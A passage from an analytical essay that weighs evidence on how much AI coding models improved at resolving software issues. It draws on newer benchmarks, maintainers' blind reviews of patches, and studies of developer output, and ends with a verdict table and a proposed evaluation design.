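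Newly collected tasks give little evidence on whether the benchmark exaggerates progress. SWE-rebench gathers tasks from recent pull requests, and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 47.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 at 52.9. In Scale's public runs, the same two models scored 43.6 and 51.9. The gains, about six and eight points, are too close together to settle the question.

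Tests in less common programming languages are further from what developers probably trained their models on most. Longtail-SWE, from November 2026, has 202 tasks in 13 languages, including Erlang, OCaml and Swift. Opus 5.5 solved 81.5 per cent, GPT-6.1 Sol 78.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 75.7. The best models' skill at resolving issues clearly extends beyond the most popular languages.

We can't tell from these results how much that skill grew over the eight months, because the researchers didn't test GPT-5. The closest evidence is their comparison of two Qwen models of the same size, in which version 3.6 solved 16.7 per cent of the tasks and version 3.8 solved 42.7 per cent. That gain may be an underestimate, because the researchers removed many tasks that version 3.8 always solved. The tasks come from public repositories, so some models may have seen the fixes.

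### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Passing the tests is itself a proxy for writing acceptable code. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

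That estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 per cent became 50 per cent. On this scale, models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Some rejected patches had poor style, while others didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

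A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a smaller rise. If maintainers always reject half of the patches that pass the tests, a 39-point rise in the share that passes means a rise of about 19 points in the share they accept. If the share they accept is always 24 points below the share that passes, both rise by 39 points. METR found that the maintainers' measure rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but considers this weak evidence. When METR counted only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

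The study used the older benchmark, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models also got only one attempt, whereas a programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, so a rejected patch doesn't prove that the model couldn't have written a good one.

### Code written and software released

If models have become much better at programming, the people who use them should get more done. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

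He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI and allowed for changes that affected the whole company. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The pull requests also got larger, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

We can't tell from the study how much of this came from better models. Output rose as developers used the tools more, over the same months in which new models came out. When the researchers tested for the effect of an invented model release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new repositories. In repositories from before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12 per cent and not statistically significant.

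In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure the effects of three generations of AI tools. Developers who had adopted all three made 180 per cent more commits (saved changes to the code), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases.

This looks like evidence that the tools write a lot of code of little value. But people still have to review code, fit it together and decide when to publish it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the simplest version of their kind of model, with one stage and equal weights, output is

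Y = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8, matching the 180 per cent increase in commits, and H doesn't change, Y rises by only 24 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by 26 per cent. With people as the bottleneck, even a perfect programming model would have a small effect on releases.

He and colleagues saw such a bottleneck form. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and automated review took over much of the work. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed didn't rise, though this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

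Demand can also limit the effect. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. A small effect on releases and a large effect on commits are therefore both weak evidence of how well the models program.

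### The verdict

Models did get substantially better at resolving described issues, but the evidence doesn't support a 57-point rise in programming ability.

| Check | How much of the rise it supports |
|---|---|
| Same model with more turns | About 39 of the 57 points, or slightly more with the earlier rerun |
| Faulty tasks | At least 12 points on sound tasks, and possibly over 50 |
| Private code | 80 to 113 per cent of the public gain, for three newer models |
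| New tasks | Too small a gain to judge |
| Less common languages | High scores in 2026, but no starting point for GPT-5 |
| Maintainers' reviews | Between about half and all of the gain, if the older results still apply |
| Developers' output | A real increase in code, with no separate estimate for better models |

A pessimistic estimate is about 12 points. It starts from the 39 points, subtracts 14 on the assumption that copying helped Fable 5 as much as it helped Opus 4.8 and didn't help GPT-5, and halves the remainder to account for patches that maintainers would reject. The most favourable estimate keeps all 39 points, and repairing the faulty tests might raise either figure. Both estimates apply only to resolving described issues, so a claim that programming ability as a whole has risen needs other evidence.

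We can't estimate how much of the gain came from practice on this type of task. Giving every model the same practice before testing would help us find out, but outsiders usually can't fine-tune the leading commercial models. These studies also don't measure whether models have improved at choosing what to build or clarifying a vague request.

The most useful single measurement would be a blind review of patches that GPT-5 and Fable 5 wrote for the same new tasks from private code. Both models would use the same harness, with no access to the internet or commit histories, and maintainers would decide which patches to merge after one round of comments. This would remove the differences in set-up, most opportunities to copy, and the dependence on faulty tests. With 300 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between the models would be at most about eight points. The study would need at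 least 600 reviews, roughly twice as many as METR collected.
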